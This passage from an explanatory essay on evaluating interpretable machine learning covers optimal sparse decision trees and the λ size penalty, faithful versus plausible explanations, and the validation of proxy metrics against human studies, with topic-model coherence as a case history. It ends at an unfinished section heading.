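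The GOSDT algorithm finds a decision tree that minimizes loss + λ × leaves and proves that no other tree scores lower. On the classic Monk 2 benchmark, CART, a standard top-down algorithm, produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 73.2% correctly. Rudin and colleagues chose this example to show that the gap exists, so it doesn't indicate how large the gap usually is. But it does show that when a tree is large and inaccurate, the cause may be the search algorithm rather than a limitation of decision trees.

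The proof is possible because the size penalty lets the program discard most candidates without evaluating them. CORELS, Angelino and colleagues' algorithm for rule lists, builds lists one rule at a time. Suppose λ is 0.01, the best complete list so far scores 0.30, and the program reaches an unfinished list of five rules that already misclassify 26% of the data. Its final score can't be below 0.26 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.31, because further rules add to the penalty and can't undo mistakes already made. The program can therefore drop this list and every longer list that starts with the same five rules.

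The penalty also limits the length of the best list. With no rules, a program can always predict the more common outcome and be wrong at most half the time, for a score of at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the penalties for more than 50 rules would exceed 0.5. A rule that applies to less than 1% of the data can't improve the score either, because it reduces the error by less than the 0.01 penalty it adds.

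The search is still hard. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for finding an optimal tree in about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features. The guarantee of optimality covers only the training data and, for CORELS, only lists made from the candidate rules the program started with.

Even so, such searches can produce findings that matter outside computer science. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is secret and may need more than 130 inputs. Typing errors in these inputs have affected people's scores. Angelino and colleagues found short rule lists that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, and they did not need to recruit judges to show this. The result undermines the claim that accuracy requires a secret and complicated model, though it doesn't show that judges would make better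 decisions with the short list.

### What λ decides

Suppose the fraud merchant is choosing between two decision trees. Tree A has 4 leaves and misclassifies 12% of payments. Tree B has 12 leaves and misclassifies 10%. With λ = 0.005, the scores are

A: 0.12 + 0.005 × 4 = 0.14
B: 0.10 + 0.005 × 12 = 0.16,

and A wins because lower is better. With λ = 0.001, A scores 0.124 and B scores 0.112, so B wins. The two trees tie when

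0.12 + 4λ = 0.10 + 12λ,

which gives λ = 0.0025.

λ sets how many extra errors are acceptable for removing one leaf. Out of 10,000 payments, tree A makes 200 more mistakes than tree B but has eight fewer leaves, which is 25 extra mistakes per leaf removed. A merchant who would accept more than 25 extra mistakes to remove one leaf should choose A. Angelino and colleagues explain their λ in the same way, noting that a value of 0.01 penalizes adding a rule as much as misclassifying 1% of the data.

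Rudin and colleagues mention two ways to choose the rate λ. A researcher can use cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the data and keeping the λ whose models best predict the part held back. Or the researcher can ask what trade-off the user wants. Cross-validation removes leaves that merely fit accidents in the training data. But if tree B makes fewer mistakes on new payments, cross-validation will favour B, whether or not any analyst can follow its twelve leaves. Nothing in the data records how hard a tree is to read, so cross-validation can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a tree that is easier to read.

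Rudin and colleagues reduce this problem by building many models that satisfy the known constraints, letting domain experts choose among them, and using the experts' reasons to refine the measure. Algorithms can now list every tree whose score is within a given tolerance of the best, called the *Rashomon set*. At λ = 0.003, tree A scores 0.132 and tree B scores 0.136. If A is the best tree overall and the tolerance is 0.005, both are in the set, and the analysts can pick the one they prefer. The researcher's λ still affects which trees they see, but it no longer determines the choice between near-ties.

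Recent work on these sets has exposed a further weakness in counting leaves. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective, error plus λ times leaves, and studies trees that look different but make identical decisions on every possible case. For example, a tree might first check whether a shipping address is new. Whatever the result, it then checks whether the card is less than a month old, and it flags the payment only if the card is. This tree has four leaves. Without the first check, it would have two and flag exactly the same payments.

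An algorithm that finds the true minimum avoids such padding, because when two trees make equal errors, the smaller one always scores better. Trees from top-down algorithms may contain it, often in forms that are much harder to spot. McTavish and colleagues studied AdaBoost models, which combine the weighted votes of many small trees, and removed more than 15% of the leaves from many of them without changing any prediction or probability. A leaf count can therefore partly reflect how an algorithm happened to represent a model.

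### Six features against three examples

The exchange rate applies only within a model class. Suppose the merchant has a linear model that uses six features and a prototype model that compares each new payment with three typical past ones. Both misclassify 10% of payments. If the score is the error rate plus 0.005 for each feature or prototype, the linear model scores 0.13 and the prototype model scores 0.115. The lower score makes the prototype model seem better.

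But each past payment might have forty features. A reader who has to check them all must read 120 items, and by that count the prototype model scores 0.70. An experienced analyst, however, might recognise each example at a glance as a familiar type of fraud, which brings the count back to three.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. They note that a prototype can contain far more information than a feature, and ask whether people can handle the two in similar numbers. What counts as one chunk also depends on the reader, since a clinician may think of several related diagnoses as one thing. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that experts sometimes prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A penalty per feature and a penalty per prototype aren't directly comparable, and only evidence about readers could show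 how to convert one into the other. Supporters of proxies can reasonably answer that the problem doesn't arise in most papers, which compare models of one kind, but it does arise for a hospital or merchant choosing between kinds.

### What people can't see in an explanation

The arguments so far rest on computed scores costing less than asking people. Another argument is that people may be the wrong judges of some questions. If a post-hoc explanation attributes a payment's risk score to the shipping address, an analyst can judge whether that sounds sensible, but not whether the model actually relied on the address.

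Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgements of its quality. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so people judge its plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparisons with explanations that people have marked as correct, because those reflect how a person thinks the model should reason, and a good method should be able to explain the model's mistakes too.

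They are most worried about explanations that are convincing but false, which could be worse than obviously bad ones. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation may take the explanation to be the model's reasoning, and legal consequences may follow.

Better performance on a task doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong, so users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the system is right 80% of the time, a user who reverses every answer with highlighted punctuation will be right every time, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

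The case is deliberately extreme, since a system that could detect its own errors could also correct them. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users to some degree. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident, for instance if explanations tend to look messier on confusing inputs. So a successful experiment with fraud analysts would show that an explanation was useful to them, but a regulator who wants to know why the model rejects certain customers would need other evidence.

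This argument rules out relying on people's opinions of explanations, but it still allows tests that involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation as one way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions the model makes. They don't expect any method to pass a strict test, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong somewhere, and researchers can nearly always find a case where it fails. They would rather have a scale that shows when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

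The argument applies to some kinds of model more than others. Rudin and colleagues hold that a sparse tree needs no separate explanation, because readers can see which features it uses and how. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to words. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Each position seems right for its own example, since a reader can follow a four-leaf tree from the first question to the answer, while attention weights are only one part of a much larger calculation.

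Good presentation makes false explanations harder to catch. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that a vivid graphic can give viewers a strong sense of understanding whether or not the graphic is faithful, though it also criticises researchers for neglecting controlled experiments with people. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, similarly warns against choosing a method by reputation, and finds that no method is best in every setting. Choosing by reputation seems common. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 47.1% of respondents said they had picked a method partly because it was popular, and 52.9% because it was easy to implement or well documented. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

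### Explanations that tell people what they expect

Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that if a field relies on human ratings, its methods could become better at suiting human biases over the years without anyone intending it. People understand and trust models more readily when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can get higher ratings by agreeing with them, even when this makes it less faithful. Researchers then publish the methods that score best and imitate them in later work.

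Herman distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful as their form allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the reader, and proposes producing them in separate steps. A researcher might first fit a tree 40 questions deep to imitate a black-box model as closely as possible, and use computed measures to check how well it does. The researcher would then cut the tree to a depth of ten, adapt it to its readers, and evaluate it with people. Because the steps are separate, everyone can see how much accuracy was lost in the simplification.

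Herman counts simplification itself as persuasion. This account separates faithfulness scores from sparsity scores, because an explanation's faithfulness to its model doesn't depend on its readers, while sparsity matters only for their sake. The argument that people are poor judges therefore supports computing faithfulness, but it is no reason to trust a sparsity score such as a decision tree's leaf count. Herman warns of a possible drift towards human biases but reports no experiment showing that it has happened or how large it is.

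### Defining correctness first

A faithfulness score is only as good as the definition of faithfulness it uses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most explanation methods began as algorithms, without a statement of the problem they were meant to solve. If no one has specified which features LIME should highlight, whatever it highlights becomes the definition of importance. Of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve.

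They show what can go wrong with a simple kind of data. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at every age. Normal pressure is 110 in younger patients and 130 in older ones. A reading of 130 then means disease in a younger patient and health in an older one. A good model has to use age to make sense of the reading, even though age by itself says nothing about who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. In Haufe and colleagues' simplest version, the first feature is

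x₁ = y − x₂,

where y is the outcome to predict and x₂ is unrelated to it. The best linear model is y = x₁ + x₂, which gives the unrelated feature just as much weight as the informative one.

Many popular attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, give suppressors non-zero scores. A doctor who sees "age" near the top of the list might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, might reject a good model. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a formal requirement that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Researchers can test a method against this requirement with artificial data, in which they decide in advance which features carry information.

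The example is also a problem for existing proxies. Masking age makes this model worse, so a method that highlights age passes the common faithfulness tests that mask features. Measuring sparsity doesn't help either, because the model has only two features and needs both. A smaller model would be less accurate, and the larger one would still contain a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues argue for computed tests in general, but against many of those in use.

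Their requirement is also not right for every purpose. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model relies on age, and for that developer a high score for age is correct. Haufe and colleagues agree that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. In their process, researchers first use interviews, questionnaires or panels to find out what each group needs. They then write a formal definition, design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted, so the initial choice of definition depends on human judgement.

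Haufe and colleagues disagree with supporters of task-based testing about how to interpret experiments in which explanations didn't help. They cite several, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, as signs that human biases get in the way of evaluating explanations objectively. Someone who cares about decisions would say that the explanations failed. Participants' poor use of an explanation is weak evidence against the claim that it correctly describes a model. But if the claim is that the explanation helps people decide, it has to work despite their biases.

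### Faithful explanations that help nobody

A complete printout of the merchant's random forest would be a perfectly faithful account of how it scores payments, but no analyst could use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues give less obvious examples. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to decide differently. It may correctly show that a rejected applicant would have got the loan if they had been ten years younger, but applicants can't change their age. A heatmap may correctly mark the lesion that led a model to flag possible breast cancer, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, the heatmap adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

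They regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient, and they object to exact metrics that have no known connection to anyone's work. They do not require faithfulness when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output, a purpose that Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights would serve well.

Supporters of proxies can accept all this and still defend computed tests as a way to reject bad explanations. A method that rates a pasted-in dog as more important than the bedroom behind it has failed, however much people like the result. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the analyst learns anything new from the explanation or can act on it before the next payment arrives.

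## The case for proxies checked against people

A computed score might predict whether an analyst learns anything from an explanation, though it doesn't measure that learning directly. On this view, using a proxy measure relies on the hypothesis that explanations with better scores will help certain people more with a certain task. If experiments support the hypothesis, researchers can compute the score thousands of times and call on experts only for occasional checks. Without those experiments, a better score may not reflect any benefit to the people who use the explanation.

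Moshkovitz and colleagues call this approach *task-grounded objective evaluation*. A researcher specifies the task, the people who do it and what counts as success, then tests whether an automated score predicts that success. Researchers have to establish the relevance of even a familiar measure, such as sparsity, for each task. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such scores to supplement experiments with people. They also think practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. That is plausible, but their survey recorded how people evaluated explanations and doesn't establish why so few used metrics.

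Moshkovitz and colleagues make this proposal as part of a broader argument that the field should put definitions and tests ahead of new methods, and they answer three possible objections to that argument. The first is that current methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and try others. They reply that clear goals and tests would apply to future methods too. The second is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner, and they answer that sound principles will achieve more in the long run. The third is that deep learning had working methods before it had theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy on shared benchmarks kept rising, while research on explanations has no comparable signal. This last reply is the most relevant here because a validated proxy could provide such a signal.

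### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested using a matrix to find out which proxies suit which uses. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how well doctors using a decision tree less than four questions deep identified pneumonia in American patients under 30.

Once enough cells have entries, a program can *factorise* the matrix, which means accounting for all the entries with a few numbers per row and column. With two numbers for each task (a and b) and two for each method (p and q), it looks for values that make

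performance ≈ a × p + b × q

as accurate as possible across the measured cells. Suppose the entries are gains in accuracy, in percentage points. The program gives a short rule p = 10 and q = 2, a full tree diagram p = 2 and q = 10, and fraud review a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The predicted gain in fraud review is then 9.2 points with the rule and 2.8 with the diagram.

The calculation doesn't show what the numbers mean, so researchers have to look at the tasks with a high value of a and guess what they have in common, perhaps time pressure. They can then test the guess in cheaper experiments on simplified tasks, for instance by giving laypeople less time.

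Doshi-Velez and Kim hope the matrix would also help with new tasks, much as a film website predicts one viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. Suppose social media moderators gain 8.4 points of accuracy from the rule and 3.6 from the diagram. Their task then has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, close to fraud review. A third method with p = 6 and q = 6 should raise their accuracy by 6 points, though no moderator has tried it.

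They also listed factors that they thought such an analysis might uncover:

| Applies to | Factor | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scope | Whether people need the model's general patterns (global) or the reasons for one decision (local) |
| Task | Incompleteness | Which part of the problem nobody could fully specify, and how serious the gap is |
| Task | Time | Moments at a bedside, or hours with a scientific dataset |
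| Task | Expertise | What users already know, and so what they can treat as one cognitive chunk |
| Method | Form of the chunks | Raw features, meaningful groups such as "neurological disorder", or prototypes |
| Method | Number of chunks | How many the explanation contains, and whether people can handle as many prototypes as features |
| Method | Structure | Whether rules or hierarchies limit how much a person must process at once |
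| Method | Interactions | Whether the chunks combine in simple ways, such as adding up |
| Method | Uncertainty | Whether the explanation includes probabilities, and how well people understand them |

Researchers can test some of these factors without the matrix. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), for example, measures how the number of cognitive chunks affects the time people take to answer questions about a set of rules.

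Filling the matrix would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. With just ten tasks and ten methods, researchers would need to measure at least 36 of the 100 cells to work out the rest, even if two numbers were enough to describe each row and column and the measurements contained no errors. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes 900 decisions per cell, so those 36 cells would require more than 32,000 expert decisions, not counting any comparison arms. And if most explanations add little to the model's prediction, as Bansal and colleagues found for the ones they tested, many cells would contain mainly noise.

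Experts are also hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted shared repositories of cases, such as loan decisions that a lawyer reviews for discrimination, linked to specialists who had agreed to evaluate methods for pay. They thought crowdsourcing tools would make this manageable, but lawyers who specialise in loan discrimination are unlikely to be on a crowdsourcing site.

*Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) discusses the matrix but proposes a less laborious approach, which is to ask users what kind of explanation they need and then design an algorithm to produce it. A chemist might want to know which part of a molecule led a neural network to its classification, while a forensic expert might want arguments for and against a conclusion. Naik and Turán don't expect this to work in every field. Asking users also leaves open the question the matrix was meant to answer,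 because people may ask for explanations that don't improve their work.

### Timing people to choose a model

A less ambitious approach is to measure people's performance on a few models and use the results to choose among many. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M).

The first term is high when the model is accurate on the data X. The second, the *prior*, expresses a preference among models. Minimising loss + λ × size is equivalent to using a prior that favours small models. Lage and colleagues replaced the size penalty with a measurement of how quickly people could work out a model's prediction for a given case. The faster they could do this, the higher the model's prior.

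They used two standard datasets, one for predicting whether a mushroom is edible and one for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For each, they trained 500 decision trees and considered only those with accuracy above 95% for mushrooms and 80% for incomes. Timing people on every tree would have taken far too long, so they used a statistical model to estimate the response time for each untested tree from the times for similar trees, along with the uncertainty of the estimate.

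The program then chose the next tree to test by subtracting the uncertainty from each tree's estimated time and taking the lowest result. If one tree is estimated to take 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another 22 seconds, give or take 6, it picks the second, because 16 is less than 18. This favours both trees that look fast and trees about which little is known. The search ran for ten rounds.

Before involving any people, the researchers simulated what happens when someone optimises the wrong proxy. They used four common proxies: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it uses, the average path length from the first question to an answer, and the average number of different features on that path. When they treated one proxy as the truth and ranked the models by another, the model that was best by the first could end up far down the list. Computing the right proxy on a small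 sample of cases was often better than computing the wrong one precisely, which suggests that a noisy measurement of people may be more useful than an exact measurement of something else.

Machine learning researchers' response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets. One person who took the same quiz ten times sped up by only about two seconds, so practice probably doesn't explain the improvement. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and at one with the fewest features on the income data. The final trees were about as fast to use as the best ones chosen by a proxy, so the benefit of timing people was learning which proxy to trust. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small group and two datasets, but the "right" proxy differed between the datasets even though the task and the type of model stayed the same.

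Lage and colleagues first tried crowdworkers, but their response times varied so much that the search would have been too expensive. They concluded that such studies should recruit the people who will use the model. They had no particular application in mind, so they measured forward simulation, and their result concerns how quickly people can follow a tree. The fraud merchant could run the same search with percent dollar regret instead of response time, but each round would need many real decisions.

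### Criteria written by experts

Experts can also contribute before the scoring starts. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to list what a good explanation should mention, then had a language model check explanations against the list. *T-FIX* covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, including predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. One of the sepsis criteria is that being over 65 raises the risk of rapid deterioration.

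An AI research tool drafted the lists of criteria from published literature, and ten experts then removed, added and revised criteria. They left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The draft may have been good, or the experts may have found it easier to accept a reasonable criterion than to think of a missing one.

To score an explanation, a language model splits it into separate claims and merges repetitions. It filters out claims that have no basis in the input or don't explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by the criteria they relate to, and rates each group's match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Each claim gets the rating of its highest-rated group, or 0 if it was filtered out or fits no criterion. The explanation's score is the average over all claims, so an explanation with five claims rated 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 scores 0.5.

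Havaldar and colleagues checked the pipeline on 35 explanations containing 295 claims. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning trained by the experts. Experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the ratings, although agreement on the medical tasks was high only after further work on the instructions. The researchers then scored explanations from six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis and from 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in text. Models that predicted more accurately did not consistently score higher.

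This validates the score as a substitute for experts' opinions of an explanation. Havaldar and colleagues leave an explanation's effect on experts' decisions to future work, so a hospital can't yet assume that doctors who read higher-scoring explanations will treat sepsis better. The score doesn't measure faithfulness either. A language model could base its prediction on an irrelevant detail in the record, then write an explanation about temperature and heart rate because doctors usually mention them. That explanation would score well despite being the convincing but false kind that worries Jacovi and Goldberg.

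### Topic models: a proxy that stopped working

Research on topic models provides a much longer record of what happens to a proxy after researchers validate it. A topic model finds themes, called topics, in a large collection of texts without human labels. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. A political scientist might see *doctor, medicine, health, patient* at the top of one list, call the topic "healthcare", and measure how often each legislator speaks about it.

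Researchers used to compare topic models by *held-out likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the words in documents it has not seen, and generally assumed that the topics were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption with two tasks. In *word intrusion*, people see a topic's five most probable words plus one that doesn't belong, and try to spot the intruder. *Apple* is easy to pick out of *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but the intruder is much harder to find if the other words have nothing in common. In *topic intrusion*, people see the start of a document with four topics and try to pick the one the model did not assign to it.

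They compared three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight crowdworkers did each task. The correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words of unseen articles about 4% higher probability than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard method. But people did worst with its topics on both tasks. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower human scores.

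The word task may have been somewhat unfair to the correlated model. That model accounts for topics that occur together, and an intruder word from a closely related topic may not look out of place. Even so, likelihood was clearly a poor predictor of what people could understand.

Chang and colleagues suggested building a computed measure that would imitate human judgements, and other researchers did so. The measure that became standard, *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), is based on how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large reference collection. For two words v and w,

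NPMI = log[P(v, w) / (P(v) × P(w))] / −log P(v, w),

where P(v, w) is the probability that both appear in the same short passage. Suppose each word appears in 1% of passages. If they appear together in 0.01%, as they would by chance, NPMI is 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, it is about 0.74. A topic scores well if its words keep each other's company.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, compared this measure with people's ratings of the topics from 2009. When they averaged the scores for each model, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the text collections. But each correlation rests on only nine models. Even if the nine were independent, a correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. They also wrote a program to spot intruders. Its results matched people's closely for whole models, but for single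 topics the correlation was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people.

Developers of topic models then largely stopped testing with people. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on newer models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, and none reported a systematic human evaluation. They relied on correlations established for older models, and most did not state which reference collection they used to compute the scores.

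Hoyle and colleagues repeated the comparison with LDA and two neural models, asking at least 15 crowdworkers about each topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found its intruders more easily than LDA's, but they rated LDA's topics higher. For single topics, automated scores correlated with human ones at 0.17 to 0.48, while one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.75.

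They also tested how reliably the metric could choose between models. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and compared the metric's result with people's judgments. When NPMI showed a significant difference, people saw no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases. The lowest rate for any metric was 19%.

One reason is that NPMI rewards obscure topics. D-VAE produced lists such as *spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae*, words that appear together but that few people know. Participants were familiar with the words only about 70% of the time for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. The neural models may also have a built-in advantage. Many use numerical representations of words that are closely related to the co-occurrence statistics behind NPMI, so they could score well without helping anyone understand the collection.

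The human tests also had flaws. One topic contained *condolences, mourns, heartfelt* and *board_of_directors*, and only 23% of participants found the intruder. Anyone who knew the *New York Times* archive might have recognised these words as the language of its death notices. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that evaluations should start from what users of topic models need.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on the way social scientists work. A participant reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from one topic and writes a label for it. The participant then rates how well each of seven other documents fits the label, and ranks them. A topic does well if these judgements match the model's scores for the same documents. The study tested 24 topics from each of two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress, and recruited at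 least four crowdworkers per topic. LDA, by then more than twenty years old, did at least as well as the two newer methods.

NPMI's ranking of the topics had almost no relationship to people's ranking. Kendall's τ between the two ranged from −0.18 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. With 24 topics per collection, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but not one as strong as the 2014 correlations seemed to suggest.

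They then built a new proxy by having language models follow the same steps as the participants. On individual documents, the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator. Ranking whole topics was harder. Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the better models, had a τ of 0.48 with the ranking from people's ratings on Wikipedia, but only 0.22 on the bills. The researchers had tuned their instructions on Wikipedia, and the bills required more background knowledge. People also hardly agreed with each other about the bills (0.09 on the same measure), so no proxy could have matched them closely.

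### What a proxy has to predict

A high correlation can hide a proxy's failure at the job researchers need it for, which is choosing between good methods. Suppose the fraud merchant tests six explanation methods, and analysts' accuracy changes as follows:

| Method | Proxy score | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −4 |
| B | 0.20 | −3 |
| C | 0.30 | −5 |
| D | 0.80 | +3 |
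| E | 0.85 | +2 |
| F | 0.90 | +1 |

The correlation is 0.91, and the proxy separates the harmful methods from the helpful ones, so it would work well as a filter. But a merchant who picked the method with the highest score would get F, the least useful of the three helpful methods. Validation should include several strong methods and report how often the proxy and people rank the same method first, as the 2021 experiments by Hoyle and colleagues did for topic models.

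The check against people should also include explanation methods that had no part in the choice of proxy. Researchers could hold back some methods for this purpose, just as they hold back some payment records to test a fraud model. The 2014 correlations came entirely from older topic models, yet researchers relied on them for neural topic models. A new method needs particular care if its developers have optimised it for the proxy, because they may have found a way to raise the score without helping anyone.

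A proxy's success on one task is limited evidence that it will work on another. Lage and colleagues found that different proxies mattered for mushroom data and income data, even when people answered the same kind of question about the same kind of decision tree. Someone who wants to use a proxy for both fraud review and loan audits needs results from both, or a good reason to think the two are alike.

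The human results must also be worth predicting. Hoyle and colleagues checked this in a ProxAnn pilot using groups of Wikipedia articles that editors had already labelled. Participants agreed closely about these groups, which suggests that the instructions were clear and that later disagreement came mostly from muddled topics. But the participants were crowdworkers rather than social scientists with a research question, so the proxy needs another check before anyone relies on it for real research.

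A serious objection is that validating a proxy for one method or task may never show that it works for another. If every new type of method and every new task needs its own experiment with people, researchers could use that experiment to compare the methods directly, without the proxy. The history of topic models supports the objection, since the field's best-validated measure failed on the next generation of models. Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix relies on the hope that a few factors explain most of the differences between tasks and methods. If they don't, researchers can't use the filled cells to predict the empty ones.

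A proxy could still save much of the work within a single task. The merchant with fifty versions of one explanation method would need 45,000 decisions to test them all at 900 each. Testing six versions to validate a proxy would take 5,400, and a program could then score the other 44. This assumes that the 44 resemble the six in whatever makes an explanation useful to analysts. Before adopting the version with the best score, the merchant could test it on analysts, which would take another 900 decisions.

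## Are sparser models easier for people to use?

Researchers who penalise a model's size to help its users assume that people find smaller models easier to use. "Easier" could mean that a fraud analyst works out the model's score faster or more accurately, follows the model more often when it is right, catches more of its mistakes, or just likes it more. Researchers have measured all of these, and the results differ. People usually work faster with smaller models and can often predict their output better, but there is little evidence so far that they make better decisions.

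### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices. The two-feature model started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-feature model kept those numbers and added weights for six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, whichever model they had.

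In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of the four versions of the model (two or eight features, with the weights visible or hidden) or to a group with no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices, then moved on to twelve new apartments. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

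Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and then makes their own estimate of $1.1 million. Their *simulation error* is $200,000, the gap between their guess and the model's prediction. A low simulation error means they can anticipate the model. Their *deviation* is $100,000, the gap between their own estimate and the prediction, and a low value means they follow the model.

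The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether participants would notice when the models were wrong. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even if the apartment has only one bedroom, so they priced both apartments too high. A participant who understood the problem would have estimated a price well below the prediction.

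### Predicting the output

The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, as the researchers had expected. In an unplanned analysis of the ten ordinary apartments, people who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model had the highest simulation error, higher than people who could see none of its weights. Sparsity mattered here because it made the visible weights usable. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights gave price estimates closer to its predictions before they saw those predictions, perhaps because they had learned how much a bathroom adds to the price.

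*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* looks more closely at what makes a model slow to read. The researchers wrote decision sets by hand to describe the food preferences of fictional aliens or the medicines that suited them. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. They answered questions about what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether a change in the alien's circumstances, such as its mood or the weather, would affect the recommendation.

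The researchers recruited 150 crowdworkers for each of the six experiments. They kept only those who passed a set of practice questions, then dropped six more who had taken over five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900. They then estimated how much each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the decision set | Seconds added in the two domains |
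|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more concept, such as a recurring combination of conditions | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Defining concepts by name on separate lines instead of writing them out inside the rules | 7.9 and 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 and 1.9 |

The effects of concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both domains, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one domain, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which one. But the estimates for the two domains are close, so about a second per line is a reasonable estimate for both.

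The researchers were surprised by how much time named concepts added. Readers had to find each definition, work it out and carry the result back to the rule, although a programmer would expect definitions to make the rules shorter and clearer. Every question on concepts also required readers to use all of them, whereas they could skip lines that didn't apply to the case. This may explain why a concept added about six times as much time as a line. If so, the time people need depends less on a model's total size than on how much of it they must process for one case.

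### Counting the work instead of the parts

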